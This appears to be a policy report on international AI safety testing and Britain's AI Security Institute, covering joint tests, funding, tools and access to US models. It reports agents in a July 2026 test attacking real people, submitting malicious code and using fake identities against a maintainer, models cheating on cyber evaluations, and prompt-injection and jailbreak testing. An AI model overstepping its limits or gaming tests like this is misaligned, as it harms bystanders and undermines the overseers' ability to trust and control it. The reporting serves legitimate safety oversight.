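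| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Names withheld | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking tasks | Not among the participants |

In the pilot, three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems. The American team scored it at 96.4 per cent, the British at 94.8 and the Singaporean at 89.9. The teams shared their code and found that the differences came from how their software read the model's answers and how long it allowed those answers to be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2. The gap was wider on reading comprehension, where scores ranged from 73.3 for the British team to 82.7 for the American team, which had spent more time refining its instructions to the model.

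The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) deliberately chose easy, widely used tests because it wanted to study the testing procedure. If cooperating institutes can get scores six points apart on school arithmetic, a government has little reason to rely on another's finding that a model falls just below a danger threshold until both know how the testers reached it.

The second exercise added languages. Members produced 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. An AI model graded the answers and native speakers checked the grades. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reported that the automated grades looked fairly similar across languages, but that the native speakers found errors, especially in languages with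 less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A country that relied on automated grading alone could therefore overestimate how well safeguards work in its own language.

The third and largest exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and use software tools to complete a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of situation. In the first, a user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In the second, the task is harmless but involves a file with hidden instructions to send away the user's money or data. In the third, a user asks for something ordinary that carries an unnoticed risk, such as posting a text that contains a password. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not cause real harm.

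The agents handled only about 40 per cent of tasks safely in English. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other, compared with highs of about 99 per cent in the earlier conversational tests. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which also failed agents for refusing harmless tasks and, in some cases, for being unable to use the tools. The models and topics had changed too. The comparison still suggests that a model's safety in conversation is a poor guide to its safety as an agent.

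AI judges also did poorly, disagreeing with human reviewers on 23 to 28 per cent of cases and usually being more lenient. In the hacking tests, run by Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office, faults in the test environment affected 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed, so some of those failures may have reflected the environment more than the model.

None of this gave the smaller members access to unreleased frontier models, as far as the published results show. The first two exercises used models that anyone could download. Members did learn where their own methods went wrong, which is a useful but modest gain.

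Singapore, like Britain, helped to lead all three exercises. In the third it ran the fraud and data-leak tests on its own software, Moonshot, and guided the other countries' reviewers. It also gave its name to the Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities that an international group of scientists published in May 2025. The list covers how to build trustworthy systems, assess their risks and control them after deployment. It binds no government. The list and the joint tests give a small country without a leading AI company a place in the field, mostly because Singapore kept doing the organising.

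### Did the United States withdraw?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, by Tony Rost of the Superintelligence Governance Institute, cites an American withdrawal from joint testing as evidence that the network now coordinates little. The record is consistent with a withdrawal. American testers helped to lead the pilot, but by February 2025 the United States appeared only among those who gave input to the hacking analysis, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) did not list it as a participant. The report on the July exercise does not mention it either. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* mentions ten countries, but it covers two exercises in one announcement, and the figure probably refers to the whole network.

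The claim about coordination holds up less well. CAISI, the American testing centre, hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025. In February 2026 its parent agency, NIST, published the network's agreed practices for automated evaluations. In the accompanying notice, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST openly stated that CAISI would use the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

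UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight practices that members agreed on. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, check the transcripts for faults and report how uncertain the results are. They should also consider different languages and cultures, a point the joint tests had illustrated. Most of these practices are ordinary good science. Five questions stayed open, including whether an evaluation should start from an account of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm, which is a rather basic question for safety institutes.

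The network turned these points into its first guidance document at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds most notably on a draft American guideline. The United States has therefore gained influence over the network's written methods, even though it stayed out of the latest joint test.

The guidance's omissions strengthen Rost's criticism. The guidance covers automated tests, mostly of what a model can do, and assumes that evaluators will use existing tests. It excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks. Those are close to the work that Britain founded AISI to do. The document is for independent evaluators who may be new to the job, so a simple starting point makes sense, and the network says it may cover the other areas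 later. But so far members have agreed on the parts of testing that raise the fewest political or security problems.

The public record of each member's work is uneven.

| Member | Part in the joint tests | Individual contribution in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Helped to lead all three | Coordinates the network |
| United States | Helped to lead the pilot; gave input to the second | Published the consensus; supplied the draft behind the guidance |
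| Singapore | Helped to lead all three | Paper on testing whole AI systems |
| France | Supplied hacking tests and agent tasks | Paper on priorities when resources are short |
| Canada | Translated and reviewed tasks; analysed transcripts | Paper on what evaluators should disclose |
| Japan | Helped to lead the second; reviewed tasks in the third | None named |
| Australia | Ran hacking tests; reviewed results | None named |
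| European Union | Ran hacking tests; analysed transcripts | None named |
| South Korea | Translated tests; ran variations | None named |
| Kenya | Wrote ten fraud tasks; translated and reviewed others | None named |

The entries for 2026 come mainly from UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which credits Singapore, Canada and France with their own papers. The other five members may have worked on the shared guidance without separate credit, so a blank entry is weak evidence that a country has stopped contributing. There is stronger evidence of a slowdown in the joint tests, since three took place within nine months and no fourth seems to have followed in the next year. Members plan to focus next on agents, the subject of the joint test that the United States missed.

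## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain coordinates the network of institutes and helped lead all three of its joint tests. It could take on that work because AISI had the largest testing team of any state-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI has grown under three prime ministers, Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, though ministers have renamed it and moved it to another part of government.

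### From one researcher to more than a hundred

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Sunak's government set up and then turned into an institute in November 2023. The technology investor Ian Hogarth joined the government in June 2023 to chair the taskforce. He recalled in AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the science department employed one AI researcher when he joined. By the time of the report, he had a team of over 30. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

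The institute hired senior people from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and by February 2024 it had begun testing unreleased models. In May it announced an office in San Francisco, so it could work closely with the Americans and recruit there.

Starmer's Labour government took office in July 2024 and kept the institute. In *Our First Year*, published that November, its director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, reported that it had tested 16 models. They also welcomed a government plan to give AISI a statutory footing, which they thought critical to its power and independence. Parliament has still not passed such a law. The institute's next director, Adam Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 models by December 2025.

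In July 2026 Burnham, newly in office, abolished the science department and moved AISI into a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025), had instead expected AISI to separate from the government and become an arm's-length body. Being close to the prime minister may help AISI's findings reach decision-makers, but it also makes the institute more dependent on each prime minister's interest.

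| Year | Prime minister | Money | Technical staff | Leadership | Place in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Sunak | About £100 million, to last until 2030 | One in June | Ian Hogarth, chair | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), first as a taskforce |
| 2024 | Sunak, then Starmer | Same commitment | Over 30 by May | Hogarth, chair; Oliver Ilott, director | DSIT |
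| 2025 | Starmer | £240 million over several years, announced in June | No figure in the annual review | Hogarth, chair; Adam Beaumont, director by December | DSIT |
| 2026 | Starmer, then Burnham | About £66 million a year; a further £120 million announced in October | Over 100 by June | Hogarth, chair; Beaumont, then Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell as directors | DSIT, then the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |

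AISI has changed directors often. Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was still interim director in mid-2026. By November de Zoete and Burnikell were in charge, and they signed a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

There has been less turnover among the scientists. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield were research directors in May 2024 and still led the research two years later. Their staying probably matters more for the quality of the tests than who runs the organisation. The biggest loss so far is Leung, who had also been the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

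### Two budget figures for one institute

AISI says its funding is £66 million per financial year. In June 2025 the government announced £240 million for it, as part of a £2 billion AI package described by Civil Service World. Some writers give both figures together, as a Mint columnist did in September 2026, and readers could easily mistake them for separate sums.

The £240 million and £66 million figures are more likely to be the same money counted over different periods. The £2 billion covers the four years from 2026-27 to 2029-30, according to Highways Magazine. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set capital budgets for four years but day-to-day budgets for only three. Spread evenly, £240 million comes to £60 million a year over four years or £80 million a year over three, and £66 million falls between the two. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* also supports a budget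 of this size, putting the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the British figure.

In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which does not give the number of years covered. Spread over three years, the money would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60 per cent. The promise followed a series of incidents in which AI models attacked real systems during tests, so public alarm seems to have helped AISI get more funding.

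AISI's funding has grown through a change of governing party and a change of prime minister. But testing is also becoming more expensive. AISI and the security company Irregular found that testers need to let recent models work for longer, and so spend more on computing, to see what they can do in cyberattacks. AISI's priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion should help with this.

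### What changed with the name

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," he said in DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. But in the same announcement he dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on issues including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. Hogarth backed Kyle and said the institute had focused on security from the start.

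Besides the planned tests for biased outputs, the founding paper had suggested tools for finding bias in training data. It did not list freedom of speech among the priorities for testing. Judging by their titles, none of AISI's blog posts from its first year or so were mainly about bias. Kyle therefore seems to have cancelled a plan more than a visible programme of work. His decision was still a loss for people who wanted the state to test AI models for discrimination, since few other bodies have AISI's access to the models.

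Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory and did not mention bias. She took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI. She pointed out that such models can be hacked and that adversaries can extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed the idea that AISI might study these risks, but warned that superficial checks could make unsafe systems appear safe. She wanted evaluators to be kept separate from partnerships with industry.

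AISI is not insulated in that way. When the government announced AISI's new name, it also announced a cooperation agreement with Anthropic, and AISI has since signed or deepened agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. But it has also published some very unflattering findings about its partners' models, including a study of GPT-6 Astra that Help Net Security covered in September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Those findings make it hard to argue that the companies have captured AISI, though outsiders cannot know what it has chosen not to publish.

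The best check on Kyle's promise is what AISI did next. AISI posted about 25 items on its blog in the year before the change of name and about 40 in the first ten months of 2026. Posts vary a lot in importance, but the institute clearly did not go quiet. Around a third of the posts in 2026 concern hacking or other cybercrime, which fits the new name. Since the change of name AISI has also published work on a wide range of other subjects:

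- whether models would sabotage research into AI safety
- how models persuade people, and whether chatbots inform or mislead voters
- whether AI systems admit to being AI when someone asks
- how easily people could lose the ability to oversee AI systems
- what AI does to productivity at work

Most of this work would have suited the institute under its former name, the AI Safety Institute. Its work on loss of control has become more detailed since the name change. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour changed with how much autonomy it had or whether it faced replacement. The persuasion study, published in *Science* in December 2025, had over 76,000 participants. Kyle's claim was wrong about bias and the new crime team, but largely right about the study of severe risks.

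### Inspect and the other testing tools

Inspect, the testing software that AISI released in spring 2024, may be its most widely used product. Testers use it to write prompts for a model, choose which software tools the model can use, run conversations of several turns and have a second model grade the answers. Two teams that use the same software can more easily see why their results differ, which was a problem in the network's first joint test.

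AISI has kept adding to Inspect. In November 2024 it published dozens of ready-made tests. In 2025 it added tools for running AI agents in isolated environments and for testing whether people can keep control of a model that works against them. In 2026 it released software for reading long records of what an agent did. Ilott and Leung wrote that other governments and some of the leading developers used Inspect, and Beaumont reported a year later that its use had spread to academics.

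Inspect, AISI's free software, is probably the part of the institute's influence that would last longest if ministers lost interest, because anyone can go on using it without the institute. It does not make AISI's results public, though an essay on AISI from CEPA, an American think tank, wrongly suggests that the institute publishes its methods and findings through it. Ilott and Leung explained that AISI holds back some results because they contain sensitive material.

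### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, covering two years of its tests. The tests examined cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The report describes what models could do in controlled tests, but does not forecast what they will do next, estimate the risk in ordinary use or recommend policies.

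| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks | Under 9% in 2023 | Around 50% in 2025 |
| Success on software tasks that take an hour | Below 5% in 2023 | Over 40% in 2025 |
| Time for AISI's testers to find a universal jailbreak | Minutes | Several hours, one model generation later |

A universal jailbreak is a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, so finding one lets an attacker make many kinds of harmful request. The UK government described the increase in the time needed to find one as a roughly 40-fold improvement. AISI's testers still got past the protections of every system they tested, and companies differed a lot in how well they protected their models. The time also depends on the attacker's methods. Two months later, AISI published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended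 systems.

Other findings dated quickly. The report estimated that the length of some cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 AISI had found that the doubling was speeding up and that recent models were ahead of its earlier trends. In December the government could also say that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in AISI's tests, but seven months later that was no longer true. The government intends to publish the report regularly.

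### Faults found before release

AISI also looks for weaknesses that companies can fix before they release a model. CEPA credits it with finding more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, all of which were fixed before launch. Beaumont reported that work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 had uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, and that an exercise with the company Grey Swan had found 62,000 in AI agents across different sectors.

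These counts are hard to compare, since one serious flaw in protections against biological weapons could matter more than thousands of minor ones. They also come from sources friendly to AISI. Beaumont ran the institute, and the CEPA essayist had a fellowship from Google, whose models AISI tests. Still, helping a developer fix a fault before launch is about the clearest benefit a testing body can provide, and AISI could do this only by testing models before their release.

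### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. They discovered that AI agents in a hacking test had been acting against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

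The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

The agents had open access to the internet, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. AISI had given them this access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking because it wanted to see the most that the models could do. Many testers worked this way at the time, but AISI already controlled network access closely in all its other evaluations, and it had no real-time monitoring designed for this one. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led an agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open access as models improved.

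AISI had had some warning. A week before the discovery, it published a finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. In April it had described an agent in one of its test environments that identified the organisation running the test and one of the operators. Cheating in a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger's software, so AISI could not have predicted the incident from these findings, but they were a good reason to check what else agents might do with an open connection.

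AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. General security monitoring caught it. Until then, the main protection was the caution of people outside the institute who did not know they were part of a test. This was a serious lapse for a body that advises others on containing AI agents.

The institute handled the aftermath much better. It published an account of its mistakes, contacted the people affected, asked METR for an outside review and paused its riskiest cyber tests. With support from the National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

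Later that month AISI (2026) published a second account, on why the model had behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in many cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not lower the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). The researchers found similar problems in models from other companies.

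These results indicate that the model was more to blame than the August report had suggested. AISI was still responsible for its open connection, and it did not claim otherwise. It wrote in October that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

AISI also used what it had learned to test GPT-6 Astra for the same kind of behaviour before OpenAI released the model in September, this time in a simulation that could not reach live systems. Help Net Security reported that the model completed an unsanctioned attack through other people's software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Testing each new model for a known failure is useful, but AISI pointed out that it will not reveal failures that no earlier model has shown.

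### A test that took five months to build

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test so far, called Zero Energy. The test, which took five months to design, build and secure, simulates the computer network of a company doing sensitive research. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test the first time AISI used it, and the institute openly acknowledged that the speed of progress had caught it off guard.

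Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The simulated network was small, had no human defenders and lacked some common protections. A setup error by AISI also gave the models an easier starting point than intended.

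The set-up error is a little worrying after July, though this time it stayed inside a simulation and AISI disclosed it with the results. The larger problem is how long tests take to build. If a test takes five months to build and the next model solves it immediately, AISI can show that the model exceeds a certain level but not by how much. More funding would let AISI build more tests in parallel, but it is less clear that it would let anyone build a hard test much faster.

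Zero Energy is also relevant to AISI's founding mission, which Sunak's government defined as preventing advances in AI from taking the country by surprise. In December 2026 the testers were surprised, but they made the discovery in a simulation and told the public, and the National Cyber Security Centre used the result to advise British organisations to review their defences. This is roughly how an early warning system should work, though the warning came later than AISI would have liked.

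### Skill, money, an early start or goodwill?

Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that it succeeded because of early political support, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. He is a former insider, but the record mostly supports his account.

AISI's early start helped mainly by bringing it people and contacts. It could recruit from leading AI companies before any other government competed for the same specialists, and those recruits helped it win the companies' trust. Being first cannot explain its whole lead, since several other governments have had institutes since 2024 and have had time to catch up. Money explains more of the gap. AISI's budget is several times that of its American counterpart and has allowed it to keep a large team together.

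There is also good evidence of AISI's skill. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. AISI was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to assess the model's safety, and it published an evaluation within a week. In July, the American centre worked with AISI on a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, although the United States had stayed out of the network's latest joint test. Australia and Germany also agreed to cooperate more closely with AISI that year. The July incident counts against AISI's judgement, but other governments and developers have continued to work with it.

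Developers' goodwill is AISI's weakest support, because AISI cannot secure it by doing better work or spending more. Without their cooperation, AISI could still test models after their release, as well as open models that anyone can download. In July 2026 it found that two leading open models performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so relying on open models would leave it roughly half a year behind in that field. It also could not test closed models with their filters switched off, which only the developers can allow. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before the model's launch in September 2026, despite AISI's money, scientists and reputation.

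## Britain's access to American models in September and October 2026

AISI gets unreleased models under voluntary agreements, mostly with American companies. No British law prevents a company from withholding a model from AISI, or a foreign government from asking it to. For AISI's first two and a half years, the main danger seemed to be that a company would refuse to cooperate. In June 2026 it became clear that the American government could also obstruct access.

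### The American restrictions of summer 2026

That month American officials found a way round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and imposed export controls in response. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, including employees of American AI companies. Anthropic took its most advanced models off the global market for several weeks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of Financial Times reporting. The European Commission responded that security was a shared concern and that the measures should not discriminate against partners. AISI had tested both models before launch and was running Mythos 5 in late July, so any interruption to its work was short.

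Also in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, called this the first such request before a launch. By July, companies needed explicit approval for the lists of partners receiving their most capable cyber models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve releases and that companies took part voluntarily. If so, a company could follow an American request over its voluntary agreement with Britain without breaking any rule.

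Even American legislators found the policy unclear. In August, senators asked the administration what process and standards it used to decide that a model was dangerous enough to restrict, including for foreign nationals. The US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) gave the administration 30 days to reply.

British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had already warned in a July report on science diplomacy that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies. They cited the recent American restrictions as an example. Their chair, Chi Onwurah, described the risk as Britain losing access "at the whim of its partners".

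The committee was concerned with technology in general, including quantum computing and space, not specifically with safety testing. It complained that the government took an "opportunistic approach" to international agreements and had no overall strategy. Onwurah also doubted that Britain could rely on using its scientific strengths to win concessions from others. That doubt matters for AISI, because its expertise is one of the few things Britain can offer in return for access to models.

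Ministers were also worried about losing access to the newest models. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations on 1 September 2026, and AISI did not get access. A British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared this was the start of a trend. Some officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but they had no confirmation. Anthropic declined to comment. The week before, it had said it was coordinating with the American government to widen access, in the United States and abroad, as quickly as possible.

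The restriction to American organisations does not fully explain why AISI missed out. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a government review, but still let AISI test it. The difference may be due to a change in American policy between the two releases.

Another possible reason is the July incident involving Mythos 5. Anthropic had since paused some external cyber evaluations, and AISI had not resumed most of the tests it had paused. But AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, so it could evidently still do the work. If the incident was the reason, it would have to be because Anthropic had become more cautious. Neither Anthropic nor the British government has publicly given this explanation.

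AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 before its launch. This was a real loss, because AISI was unusually well placed to check Anthropic's report that the model had improved on Mythos 5, which had misbehaved on AISI's own systems. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5, though Anthropic cautioned that the test did not predict behaviour in real use.

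AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, that according to Anthropic no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 at its release. He stressed that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra and was in daily contact with developers, including Anthropic. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, had already complained on 7 September that AISI had left his committee's request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months.

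De Zoete also wrote that AISI's relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", Mint reported. This is a fair point about capability, because if two companies' best models are about equally good at hacking, testing one gives a government a decent idea of what the other can do. Testing one model is a weaker guide to how another will behave. AISI had found that the rate of unsanctioned attacks varied widely even among OpenAI's own models, and testers would learn even less about Mythos 5.1 from another company's model.

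### The White House request

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June.

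The official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. "They're American companies," the official said, and this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra weeks earlier, unless American testers had finished with that model first. By the official's account, the request only delayed British testing until after the American tests, but a delay can still do a lot of damage if it pushes the British tests past the launch date.

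A British official, also speaking anonymously, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply. Publicly, the British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the Americans and the companies. The report came at an awkward time because Burnham was in New York that week to propose a leading role for AISI in AI safety.

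Several outlets linked the White House request to Mythos 5.1. Mint wrote that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* said the request had led Anthropic to withhold the model. The link is plausible, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's report, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

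### What the minister announced in October

On 12 October, Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models. He said the government had been working with Washington and the companies to "retain access" to the most powerful models before their release, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He did not say that Britain had lost access and regained it. The talks had run from a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York.

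The Telegraph and Bloomberg described the news more dramatically, as a reversal of American policy, and the Telegraph reported that it followed lobbying by Narayan. Bloomberg's story, published by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, quotes Narayan but no American official, and does not set out the terms of any agreement. The United States may have dropped its demand to test first, or it may have kept the demand and promised to finish in time for AISI to test before launch. Under the second arrangement, a slow American review could use up AISI's testing time.

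Narayan's choice of example is also odd, because Politico's report named OpenAI and Anthropic, but the only model he named came from Google. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* noted that Google had said it would restrict access to that model, Gemini 4 Argon, to vetted cybersecurity experts, so AISI's access was significant. But AISI's work on it is not evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing their models. On that point, the public had only Narayan's statement that he was "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest generation.

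The table gives AISI's position on each model.

| Model | Developer | Release | AISI's access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September, American organisations only | None before release | De Zoete's letter |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | Tested before release | De Zoete's letter and AISI's published results |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | Unclear | Anonymous reports of a request to withhold |
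| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | Unclear | Anonymous reports of a request to withhold |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Vetted experts, under Google's announced plan | Under test by 12 October | Narayan's speech |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | By the end of 2026 | Tested; results published on 1 December | AISI's published results |

### Access since October

The Zero Energy results for GPT-6.2 Astra are the best public evidence that OpenAI has continued to cooperate, but they do not establish that AISI had access to the model before its release.

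There is less evidence about Anthropic. Pip White, who runs the company's business in Britain and Ireland, told Byrne in a letter on 4 December that Anthropic greatly valued its work with AISI "on the safety and security of our models" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White did not say which models, or whether AISI had received them before launch. The letter suggests that the relationship continued after September, but it does not show whether AISI has regained its earlier access.

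White was writing to refuse a request from Parliament, made by Byrne, for the unredacted version of METR's report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. She refused because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but she accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. Byrne's reply, sent the same day under the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that keeping secrets from competitors was no reason to keep them from a committee responsible for scrutiny. Like AISI's testers, MPs were asking an American company for something they could not easily get elsewhere.

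Burnham's government has made AISI more central to its foreign policy. On 30 November, Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries and asked developers to work with the institute on new standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Other governments will find that offer more attractive if AISI has tested the newest models, so losing access to those models would damage Britain's standing abroad as well as its security.

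### Held at Washington's pleasure, or a relationship that works?

The decisions about Britain's access were made in Washington, which supports the view that British leadership depends on American goodwill. AISI's agreements with the companies did not protect it once the White House intervened, and Britain had to ask the US government to reconsider. The US government had also restricted foreign access to frontier models only three months earlier, so the September intervention was not an isolated event. Narayan himself would not promise that the October arrangement would last.

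AISI is also likely to lose access when it needs it most. Models that are unusually good at hacking are the ones the American government has the strongest reason to hold back and Britain has the strongest reason to test. The number of models AISI has tested could therefore be high even if the most dangerous ones were missing.

The more favourable reading is that a close ally raised a problem and got a quick answer. Narayan made his announcement less than three weeks after Politico's report and about six weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1. No organisation outside the United States had that model at its release, so Britain was not singled out. Britain has also generally got access sooner than its neighbours. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos in September, five months after Anthropic first announced it, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing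 Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. AISI had published an evaluation of the first Mythos model within a week of that announcement. AISI also had GPT-6 Astra before its release, while ENISA got it about a week after.

These comparisons are good evidence that Britain has a privileged relationship with the companies and with Washington, but they don't show that the relationship is secure. It took a minister, a royal gathering and weeks of talks to keep access that had been routine until the summer, and Britain cannot repeat that for every new model. Even a short gap in access matters because models are improving so quickly. AISI found that by February the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling in under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. A six-week gap is more than a quarter of that doubling time.

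The pessimists seem right about who controls access, but Washington has so far been willing to restore it, as the optimists say. Better evidence would be AISI getting pre-release access to a model the White House considers dangerous, without ministers having to lobby for it. Mythos 5 came close to this, but Mythos 5.1 did not.

Narayan said in October that he would not accept a future in which Britain depends on technologies "it cannot understand or control", as Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reported. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should not need the developers' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Such a law would give AISI a claim on the companies, but it would not bind the White House. If Britain demanded a model and the United States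 ordered its developer to withhold it, the developer would have to disobey one government or keep the model out of Britain.

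## Britain's promised AI law and its G20 proposal

Under a British law on model testing, AISI would no longer depend on the companies' consent, though the law would not bind the White House. Before taking power in 2024, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but it has still not introduced a bill. Burnham, the party's second prime minister since 2024, wants countries to agree on international principles first.

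### How the promise slipped

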